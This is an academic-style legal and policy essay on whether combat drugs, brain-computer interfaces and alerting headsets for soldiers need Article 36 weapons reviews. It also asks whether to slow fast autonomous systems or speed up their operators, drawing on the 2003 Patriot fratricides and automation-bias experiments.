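The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means of warfare" or "method of warfare". Lawyers generally use "weapon" for something that can injure or kill people, or damage or destroy objects. "Means of warfare" is broader and, under a common definition that Buchan adopts, includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A method of warfare is how forces use their weapons and means, such as bombing from high altitude. In *Means Methods and Machines*, Mahaseth (2026) sees human enhancement as one of the technologies that are hard to fit into legal categories built around weapons.

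States disagree most about what counts as a "means" of warfare. Moulin reports that Germany includes instruments that affect particular offensive or defensive capacities, while the British armed forces treat "means" and "weapons" as the same thing. The French manual refers to weapons, projectiles and substances.

A stimulant tablet is not a weapon. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner treat drugs for a state's own troops as a clear case, because the drug itself does not injure the enemy or destroy anything. It is harder to say why the tablet is not a means of warfare, since it can increase an air force's offensive capability by keeping a lone pilot awake on a nine-hour patrol. But coffee and regular meals also help, and a definition that covered everything that keeps a pilot going would be useless. The tablet's effect on the bombing is indirect, because it acts on the pilot, who then has to decide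 what to bomb. (The French definition might seem to include the tablet as a "substance", but it presumably refers to substances used against the enemy.)

There is a better case for calling some uses of the tablet a method of warfare. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner accept that an enhancement can be a method of warfare if it is an integral part of how a force attacks. An air force that planned very long single-pilot missions on the assumption that pilots would take stimulants would come close to meeting that condition. If it did meet it, reviewers would have to examine the whole type of mission. The air force could reply that Article 36 covers only new methods and that it has given tired pilots Dexedrine for decades, but it could not say the same of a new drug that made 30-hour missions possible.

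The headset that stimulates the brain when attention drifts is a borderline case. Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest that a system that monitors soldiers for medical reasons may need a weapons-type review if it can also stimulate the brain and change how they perform. This would cover the headset, but a pill can change performance too. It might be more useful to ask whether the device responds to what the operator is doing during an attack. A headset built into a drone's control station could change the current because the operator had paused over a target, which would affect the use of force fairly directly. If trainees wore the same headset only in a classroom, there would be little reason to call it a means of warfare.

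An interface that alerts a soldier to threats fits the broader definitions more easily. Buchan discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to press reports, searches data and marks suspected members of armed groups as possible targets. Analysts check the results and officers make the final decisions. In Buchan's view, Lavender is still a means of warfare because it informs the choice of targets, while software that only maps terrain is not. By that reasoning, an interface that warns "enemy on the left" needs a review even if the soldier decides whether to shoot.

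Under the British definition, the alerting interface might not need review unless it was part of a weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that reviewers of a missile system should consider a targeting sensor acquired as part of it. An interface that sends alerts to a soldier with an ordinary rifle has no such connection to the rifle.

A brain interface that fires a weapon is the easiest enhancement to classify as needing review. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner class an interface for operating armed drones as a means of warfare because it is part of the weapon system. A narrow definition of "weapon system" could still exclude it. The U.S. Army's 1979 regulation limited the term to components that directly injure or damage something, such as munitions. Koecke objects that such a definition would treat a machine gun spinning uncontrollably on a remote-controlled vehicle the same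 as one in a soldier's hands, because the bullets are the same.

### Is the soldier a weapon?

In their 2013 report *Enhanced Warfighters*, Lin, Maxwell Mehlman and Keith Abney considered treating the soldier as a weapon. Moulin quotes their reasoning that robots are plainly weapons the law can regulate, but that a cyborg is part human and part machine, and it would be difficult to identify the point at which a person becomes a robot. They suggested that a "simpler solution" would be to say that humans are weapons.

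Treating every soldier as a weapon avoids having to draw a line, but a state might then have to review each new training course, or explain why a course that makes recruits better shots is not a modification. Koecke reports firm criticism that the proposal reduces people to instruments, contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the law. A difference can also exist without an exact boundary, as it does between evening and night.

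Two other legal scholars, Rain Liivoja and Luke Chircop, think a soldier could be called a weapon only if a technology erased his human agency, which they explain as the ability to exercise free will, and turned him into an automaton or a remotely controlled body. Moulin quotes their view that a soldier on drugs does not become "a mere instrument" as long as he has that agency. In *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025), UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, lists the real-time control of soldiers through brain interfaces as a possible military use, but one of the more speculative.

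Liivoja and Chircop are readier to treat soldiers as part of a means of warfare. They think a soldier becomes part of one when implanted electrodes connect him to a weapon so closely that it is difficult to separate the two. Electrodes outside the head would not have this effect. The distinction makes sense when a soldier is captured, because he can take off an electrode cap but not an implant. It is less useful for a weapons review, because if the same brain response fires the same gun, civilians face the same danger wherever the electrodes are.

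Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner hold that the technology may be a weapon, for example an artificial arm that can fire a munition, but that the soldier is not. They acknowledge that future devices might make this distinction harder to maintain.

### Does needing a brain make the soldier part of the system?

Koecke accepts that the soldier is not a weapon, because even in Mode B he keeps his freedom of action. But she concludes that he becomes part of a weapon system, and therefore a means of warfare, while remaining a combatant.

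She starts from a definition of a weapon system as one or more weapons together with everything they need for self-sufficiency, including personnel. She argues that a rifle is self-sufficient once somebody pulls the trigger, and an enemy who captures it can fire it at its owner. An enemy who captured the vehicle with the machine gun could not do this, because the gun fires only on signals from the soldier with the implant. His brain therefore functions as a mechanical part, acting as the button in Mode A and as both the button and the processor in Mode B.

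The comparison with the captured rifle does not prove this. If a rifle unlocked only with its owner's fingerprint, an enemy who captured it could not fire it, but the owner would not be part of the rifle. And if engineers could recalibrate the interface for another soldier, the vehicle would need somebody's brain but not that particular soldier's, much as a rifle needs somebody's finger to pull the trigger.

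The argument about self-sufficiency also compares the two weapons at different moments. A rifle needs a person to aim it before the trigger is pulled, and the machine gun too works by itself once the computer has decoded the soldier's command. Koecke anticipates this objection for Mode A and replies that the soldier with the interface "invites the targeting process into his body". But a sniper who steadies her breathing and judges the wind also does much of the targeting with her body.

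Koecke could rely on the word "personnel" in the definition, but then the conclusion would not be specific to brain interfaces. Moulin finds the same wording in a 2018 American military dictionary. Taken literally, that wording makes every artillery crew part of a weapon system. This may be a sensible way to list what an army needs to operate a gun, but it is little help in determining the crew's legal status.

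Mode B raises a problem that the artillery crew does not. In an autonomous weapon, software would classify the figure on the screen, and reviewers would test that software. In Mode B the soldier's unconscious response classifies the figure, so reviewers would have to test his response. They could do this without calling him a means of warfare, because the interface is already one, and Lawand's guide warns against assessing a means in isolation from its expected method of use. The interface depends on the soldier's brain to work, so a review that ignored his responses would be incomplete.

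Lubell and Al-Khateeb give a further reason to study the user. The law normally treats a weapon as a tool that carries out a person's intention, but they write that with some interfaces "the weapon itself can affect the intention". The reviewer of an ordinary rifle can check that it hits what the soldier aims at, and leave his choice of target to training and discipline. An interface that scans for threats and sends warnings to the soldier's brain has already influenced that choice, so even a perfectly accurate rifle may hit the wrong person. This concern applies whether or not the soldier is legally part of the system, and it applies to the alerting interface as much as to the trigger.

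### Has any state reviewed an enhancement?

Israel has publicly come closest to reviewing a soldier's enhancement, but Moulin cites its 2016 statement only as raising the possibility of weapons reviews for brain-machine interfaces. States usually keep their weapons reviews secret, so it is hard to know what others have done. UNIDIR describes military neurotechnology as still at a very early stage, with much of the research confined to laboratories in a few countries. So states may have had few devices to review, except at the research stage.

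The international guidance is also old. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* mentioned in 2019 that an update to the ICRC's guide was coming, but Buchan's 2026 article still relies on the 2006 edition. Recent scholarship has concentrated on AI. Much of it can be applied to brain interfaces, though with these the user may change as well as the software.

### What reviewers could test

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, which for a night-shift drone crew includes use by tired operators. Suppose an alerting interface wrongly flags 2 in 100 unarmed people as threats when the operators testing it are rested, but 8 in 100 after they have been awake for 20 hours. The 2-in-100 figure would be a poor basis for approving the interface for night shifts. Reviewers could limit how long operators may have been awake when they use it, or ask the engineers to fix the problem before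 approval.

Reviewers would also need to know how the device affects judgment. They could test this with recorded footage, but a single accuracy score could be misleading. For example, a headset might reduce the number of fighters an operator misses from ten out of 100 to five, but raise the number of civilians she attacks from two out of 100 to four. Her accuracy score would improve because her total errors fall from twelve to nine, even though she attacks twice as many civilians.

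Buchan points out that developers often can't explain why an AI system behaves as it does, so even a good record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". An interface that relies on unconscious brain responses adds another step that is hard to explain, because the soldier may not know why his brain reacted to one picture and not the next. If the experts cannot satisfy the reviewers, Buchan suggests limiting an AI system to defensive tasks, predictable surroundings or direct human control. Koecke would reject the reactive trigger altogether because the soldier cannot veto a shot.

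An off switch matters for surrender as well as for control, since captors may refuse to spare a soldier whose implant they think is still active. A soldier might also pretend to surrender while silently using the implant to call in a strike. Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest that he could declare the implant and show that it is off, and that his captors could check that it is not transmitting. They expect checking to be the hardest step, since no army wants to show the enemy how its equipment works. An unconscious soldier can't operate the switch, so the warring parties might need an agreed way to deactivate such implants. Reviewers could also ask whether an enemy doctor could treat the soldier without knowing how the device works.

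Anyone investigating a suspected unlawful attack would need a log of every brain response, warning and change of current, and reviewers could require one before approving the device. The army could also use the log to compare errors in service with errors in the trials, and reopen the review if the device did much worse in the field.

Buchan thinks a state needs to review a device again if a software update or other modification materially changes it, but does not need to review it continuously. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not be a material change, but altering cyber-defence software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would be. Australia's official guide, which Buchan cites, supports reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their life. For an alerting interface, a new battery display would be trivial, but a lower threshold for calling something a threat would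 clearly be material.

A system that learns from its user is a harder case because it can change a little every day without anyone installing an update. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on reviews of cyber weapons for guidance on when learning systems should trigger a review. One practical answer is to freeze the software between reviews. Another is to let it learn within limits and retest it whenever its error rate changes by more than a set amount.

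Operators can also change after a review. Suppose reviewers approve an interface after testing it on crews who have taken no drugs, and the crews later start using modafinil. The device is the same, but the tests no longer show how its actual users will respond to its warnings. Reviewers could specify in the approval which drugs operators may take. They would then be examining a stimulant's effect on targeting, even though the drug alone would not have needed a weapons review.

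### Who checks the tablet?

If a pilot takes the tablet and flies an ordinary aircraft, no weapons reviewer has to consider the tablet. Medical rules, such as those on the ground trial and the consent form, provide some oversight. If the drug is experimental, research ethics also apply, and Moreno and colleagues stress that soldiers have a unique status as experimental subjects. But these safeguards mainly protect the person who takes the drug. A regulator that approves modafinil for narcolepsy, for example, has no reason to check whether it makes a pilot quicker to bomb a truck.

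The duty to take precautions requires commanders to consider the civilians an attack might harm, and Additional Protocol I also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. A commander can decide on the night of a mission not to send a particular pilot, but he cannot find out that night whether a drug makes crews misidentify civilians more often. The service that issues the drug would have to test that in advance.

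The duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law may offer a legal basis for such tests. Buchan argues that it requires states to check weapons before fielding them, and it seems reasonable to extend the argument to drugs. A state that must ensure its forces obey the targeting rules should not issue a drug without checking that they can still apply those rules after taking it. It could do this without classifying the drug as a weapon, by adding a lawyer and a targeting specialist to the panel that approves drugs for aircrew. They could ask for data on mistaken attacks in simulations as well as on heart rate and sleep.

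## Is it better to speed up the operator or slow down the machine?

An air force that has tested a stimulant or an interface still has to decide whether it needs one. A fighter pilot who supervises up to five armed drones may receive more alerts than she can judge. The air force could try to make her faster, but it could also send her fewer alerts and give her more time to judge each one.

### Four ways to deal with a fast machine

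Enemark compares three responses. The air force could give up human control and let the drones choose and attack targets themselves, which he thinks could be too risky militarily and ethically unacceptable. It could build limits into the machine, as Gillespie has proposed, for example by capping its data-processing speed, but Enemark thinks this could clash with the need to outpace an enemy. The third option is to enhance the pilot. He thinks drugs are unsuitable because they take time to act and the pilot needs much more than alertness. He also rejects a brain interface, because of the danger to captured pilots and the risk that the pilot would come to feel at one with the AI.

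He concludes that air forces should keep requiring drones that a pilot can control without such enhancement. This seems right, but the pilot still gets the same number of alerts. If the drones are too fast for an unenhanced pilot, somebody has to slow them down or restrict what they do, which is close to the option he called problematic.

A fourth option is to decide more in advance. Orders and software can confine the drones to certain areas, times and types of target, which can reduce the number of decisions the pilot has to make in combat. Enemark mentions such restrictions, but mainly as a preliminary to those decisions.

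### Two seconds for each alert

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the five drones sends the pilot six alerts a minute, and she must decide whether to attack after each one. With 30 alerts a minute, she has two seconds for each. If she needs half a second to answer by hand, she has 1.5 seconds to think. A brain interface that cut her response to 0.2 seconds would give her 1.8 seconds. An interface that only speeds up her response could not do much better, because even an instant response would leave her only two seconds to think.

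The air force could give her the same 1.8 seconds by reducing the alerts from 30 a minute to 26. At three alerts a minute, she would have about 20 seconds for each, which is enough to zoom in, look again and perhaps ask somebody else.

The air force still has to do something with the other 27 alerts. If the drones discard them, some targets will escape, and whoever sets the filter decides which. Ten people could take three alerts each, or the pilot could supervise a single drone and have ten seconds per alert. Each option means using more people or giving up some targets, which is why an interface looks attractive. But the interface might not give her any extra time. With a response time of 0.2 seconds, she could get through 35 alerts a minute, and if a commander raised the rate to 35, she would have the same 1.5 seconds as before.

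An air force can also save time by moving the supervisor. Enemark notes that a satellite link between continents delays video and commands by up to a few seconds. Putting the supervisor in a jet near the drones removes most of that delay, so it may save several times as much time as the interface does in this example.

### What enhancement can shorten

Enhancement can shorten some parts of a decision. A stimulant can help a tired operator notice an alert, an alerting interface can direct her attention sooner, and an active BCI can replace the movement of her hand. It is much less clear whether anything can help her weigh reasons faster. In the chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt argues that training can speed up quick, habitual responses to a point, but that nobody can accelerate slow, reflective reasoning.

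Some of the delay comes from outside the operator's head. The drone crew watching the walled compound had to wait because the children had not yet climbed out of the truck, and no interface could have shortened that wait. The same is true when an operator waits for smoke to clear or for a lawyer to answer.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado's identification equipment did not reply to the battery's query. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had held fire,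 the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew had a minute, thirty times as long as the pilot with five drones has for each alert, so a lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on spotting false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was flying nearby. A faster operator would have fired sooner. To use the minute well, the crew needed a reason to doubt the screen and a way to check it.

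Commanders then built a pause into the system. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a "second look" before a missile left. Soon afterwards, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. His order ended the pause, because in automatic mode the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready, which he either did not know or did not remember. A launcher fired, and the missile destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

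An earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), puts these mistakes at two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 per cent. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, blames automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on an automated system, which he attributes more to years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders than to careless crews. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, had described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A stimulant might help with the boredom, but it would not have corrected the wrong symbol that the crew saw.

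People under pressure can also trust a machine too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Experiments on haste and trust

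In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) showed 17 volunteers the view from a virtual drone and asked them to classify objects on the ground as targets or non-targets. They had 2.5 seconds for each, not much more than the pilot in the example. An AI showed its own verdict by colouring a marker red or blue. When the AI was wrong, the volunteers were right 50.2 per cent of the time if it had answered instantly, which is about chance, and 61.1 per cent of the time if it had answered after a delay. Baker and colleagues think the delay allowed people to form their own view first. However, the slower AI was also more accurate overall, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from timing.

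The volunteers also wore sensors that recorded their brain activity. When the fast AI was wrong, software using these recordings classified the objects correctly 70.1 per cent of the time. The brain signals seemed to contain information that was missing from the button presses. This is one of the better arguments for a brain interface, though it supports using one to check the AI's influence rather than to act faster.

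Even so, changing the AI seems to have helped more than reading people's brains. Baker and colleagues simulated teams of eight by combining individual volunteers' answers. When the fast AI was wrong, adding brain signals raised the teams' accuracy from 74 to 82 per cent. When the slower AI was wrong, the teams were 100 per cent accurate using button presses alone. The team members never worked together, though, and people who can talk might correct each other's mistakes or spread them.

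*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a medical experiment, is less relevant to weapons but better isolates the effect of haste. Participants who assessed tissue samples with an AI's help relied on its advice slightly more under time pressure (0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1) than without it (0.49). Their confidence hardly changed, so they gave little sign of noticing the effect.

Training may help people resist bad advice. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. They changed them just over half as often as 702 young people with some university education who had taken an earlier version of the test. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers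 described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but this description made almost no difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians, and suggest that military education may be part of the reason. But the cadets were also much better at the task: in practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians were practically guessing, which gave them a good reason to take advice, so the comparison is fairly weak evidence for the value of training.

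### Review times in current wars

Evidence about haste in real targeting is even weaker. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on each target that the Lavender system suggested in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders had chosen to accept.

In the American war against Iran, software called the Maven Smart System reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. It helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Those minutes are the time it took to put a target in front of a commander. He may have spent more or less time judging it, since neither account includes a measured review time.

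Faster preparation could give people more time to judge. If software prepares a target in five minutes instead of five hours, a commander can spend half an hour deciding and still finish more than four hours earlier. But he can also spend two minutes deciding and move on to the next target. Kahn and colleagues report that American units using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the war in Iraq. An army that kept even a few dozen of the people no longer needed to prepare targets could have them check each target for much longer.

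### Is an interface the only way to keep up?

In 2020 the research organisation RAND suggested that brain interfaces might be "the only way" to keep people effectively engaged in wartime decisions and in step with machines. This forecast applies only if AI speeds up operations beyond the pace of human decision-making, a hypothesis that some American scholars call hyperwar. RAND also cites laboratory studies which indicate that interfaces may make decisions faster and more accurate, but it leaves open whether people could make meaningful decisions at such a pace.

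The alerts example gives a reason for doubt. At 30 alerts a minute, the interface gives the pilot a fifth more time to think about each alert. At 60 it gives her 60 per cent more, but that is only 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5. At 120 she has no time to think without the interface and 0.3 seconds with it. As the machines get faster, an army would seem to need the interface more, but the pilot could do less with the time it saved.

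RAND's forecast is more plausible if the interface also changes how the operator takes in information. RAND imagines an AI that analyses a drone's data and sends the results directly to the relevant parts of her brain. If this spared her several seconds of searching through five video feeds, it would save far more time than answering faster would. But she would then be judging the AI's account of the scene, which she might find hard to tell from her own.

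The case for built-in limits does not depend on advances in neuroscience, and a limit can slow some of the machine's actions without slowing others. A drone could dodge a missile in milliseconds and still hold its fire for 20 seconds after alerting the pilot. Enemark's objection about outpacing the enemy is strong when two armed aircraft are about to fire at each other, but much weaker when the target is a truck parked at a compound. The truck may drive away in those 20 seconds, but it is unlikely to shoot the drone down.

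Engineers could also use brain signals to slow the machine. Enemark cites a report that Tempest, a fighter jet under development for the Royal Air Force, would monitor the pilot's brain signals and let an AI take over if stress overwhelmed her. If the AI also took over the weapons, it would do so just when she was least able to supervise it. A safer design would use the same signal to reduce the number of alerts, or to stop the drones from attacking until she had recovered.

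### Who sets the pace?

Koecke argues that armies help set the pace of combat through the weapons they choose, so a state cannot adopt a trigger that fires on an unconscious brain response and then use the resulting pace to justify needing it. She adds that high speed affects both sides and a ban would bind both, so neither would be at a relative disadvantage.

The argument about a self-created pace also applies against other enhancements. An air force that assigns five drones to one pilot can't treat her 30 alerts a minute as proof that she needs an implant, because it could have assigned her one drone. The argument doesn't apply if the enemy set the pace. A fast enemy can leave the pilot time for fewer checks in a particular fight, but she must still make the ones that remain possible.

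Koecke's claim about a ban assumes that the other side obeys it. If two air forces agree to make their drones wait ten seconds before firing, and one secretly cuts the wait to two, its drones get the first shot. If both cheat, neither gains an advantage and both make more mistakes. Both would do better to keep the agreement, but each has reason to fear that the other won't. The wait is also only a software setting, which outsiders can hardly inspect and an engineer could change in minutes.

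However, a cheater would probably gain little from the reactive triggers Koecke wants to ban. A reactive trigger has to wait a fraction of a second for the soldier's brain to respond, and modern software can classify a picture faster than that. An enemy who cared only about speed would leave the brain out. Koecke expects her ban to limit both sides to the speed of conscious human decisions or of computers, and the computers may well be faster. A state could therefore give up reactive triggers at little risk, even if its enemy did not, but this would hardly slow the fighting. To slow it, a ban would also have to cover autonomous weapons, and states have not yet agreed on a treaty about those.

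### Decisions made in advance

People can make some of the slow decisions before the fast part of an operation begins. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first work with the system in exercises, trials and simulations. A simulation of a very fast system would run slowly enough for them to review each of its decisions, while one of a submarine drone that does almost nothing for weeks would run faster than real time. They would then consult experts and set out in the directive what the system may do. After an incident, lawyers could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed.

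A directive for the pilot with five drones might allow attacks on mobile radars in a particular valley for two hours, require her approval to attack any other vehicle, and forbid attacks near the town. If the directive settled 27 of the 30 alerts each minute, she would have about 20 seconds for each of the other three.

The medical comparison has a weakness, because a commander's directive, unlike a patient's, puts other people at risk. The commander also cannot foresee every situation, such as a family driving through the valley in a van with equipment on its roof that looks like a radar. Such a directive is therefore safest in places with few civilians, and only if the drones hold fire and ask the pilot whenever something doesn't match what the commander expected. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems will behave predictably enough, and she does not specify what the law should require.

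### Missile defence

In missile defence, a delay can kill the people the operator is trying to protect. If a warhead will land in 40 seconds and an interceptor needs 30 to reach it, the operator has ten seconds to decide, and a compulsory wait of 20 seconds would amount to a decision not to fire. An interface that saved her 0.3 seconds would give her little extra time.

Even Hawley, who began warning the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in the early 1990s, accepts that shooting down ballistic missiles is too complex and too fast for direct human control. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and a probable ninth. None of the nine missiles killed anyone in the coalition or caused any damage.

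The system's serious failure was misclassifying aircraft as missiles, and people have to deal with most of its causes before an alert sounds. British investigators of the Tornado incident thought the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much too broad, because they covered many types from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. The Defense Science Board recommended better identification equipment, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator control over what the system did.

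According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot used it in a much more crowded part of the sky, and mostly as an all-or-nothing setting. A more flexible system could fire automatically at objects that behaved like ballistic missiles, but wait for an operator if an object might be an aircraft. This could have saved the Tornado but not the F/A-18, because in that case the system classified interference as a ballistic missile.

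Commanders therefore also need to consider how many friendly aircraft are in the area. The Defense Science Board thought that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but it was a poor match for a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. If commanders expect a heavy attack, it may be safer to keep friendly aircraft out of the area and let the system fire automatically than to rely on a crew to tell aircraft from missiles in under a minute.
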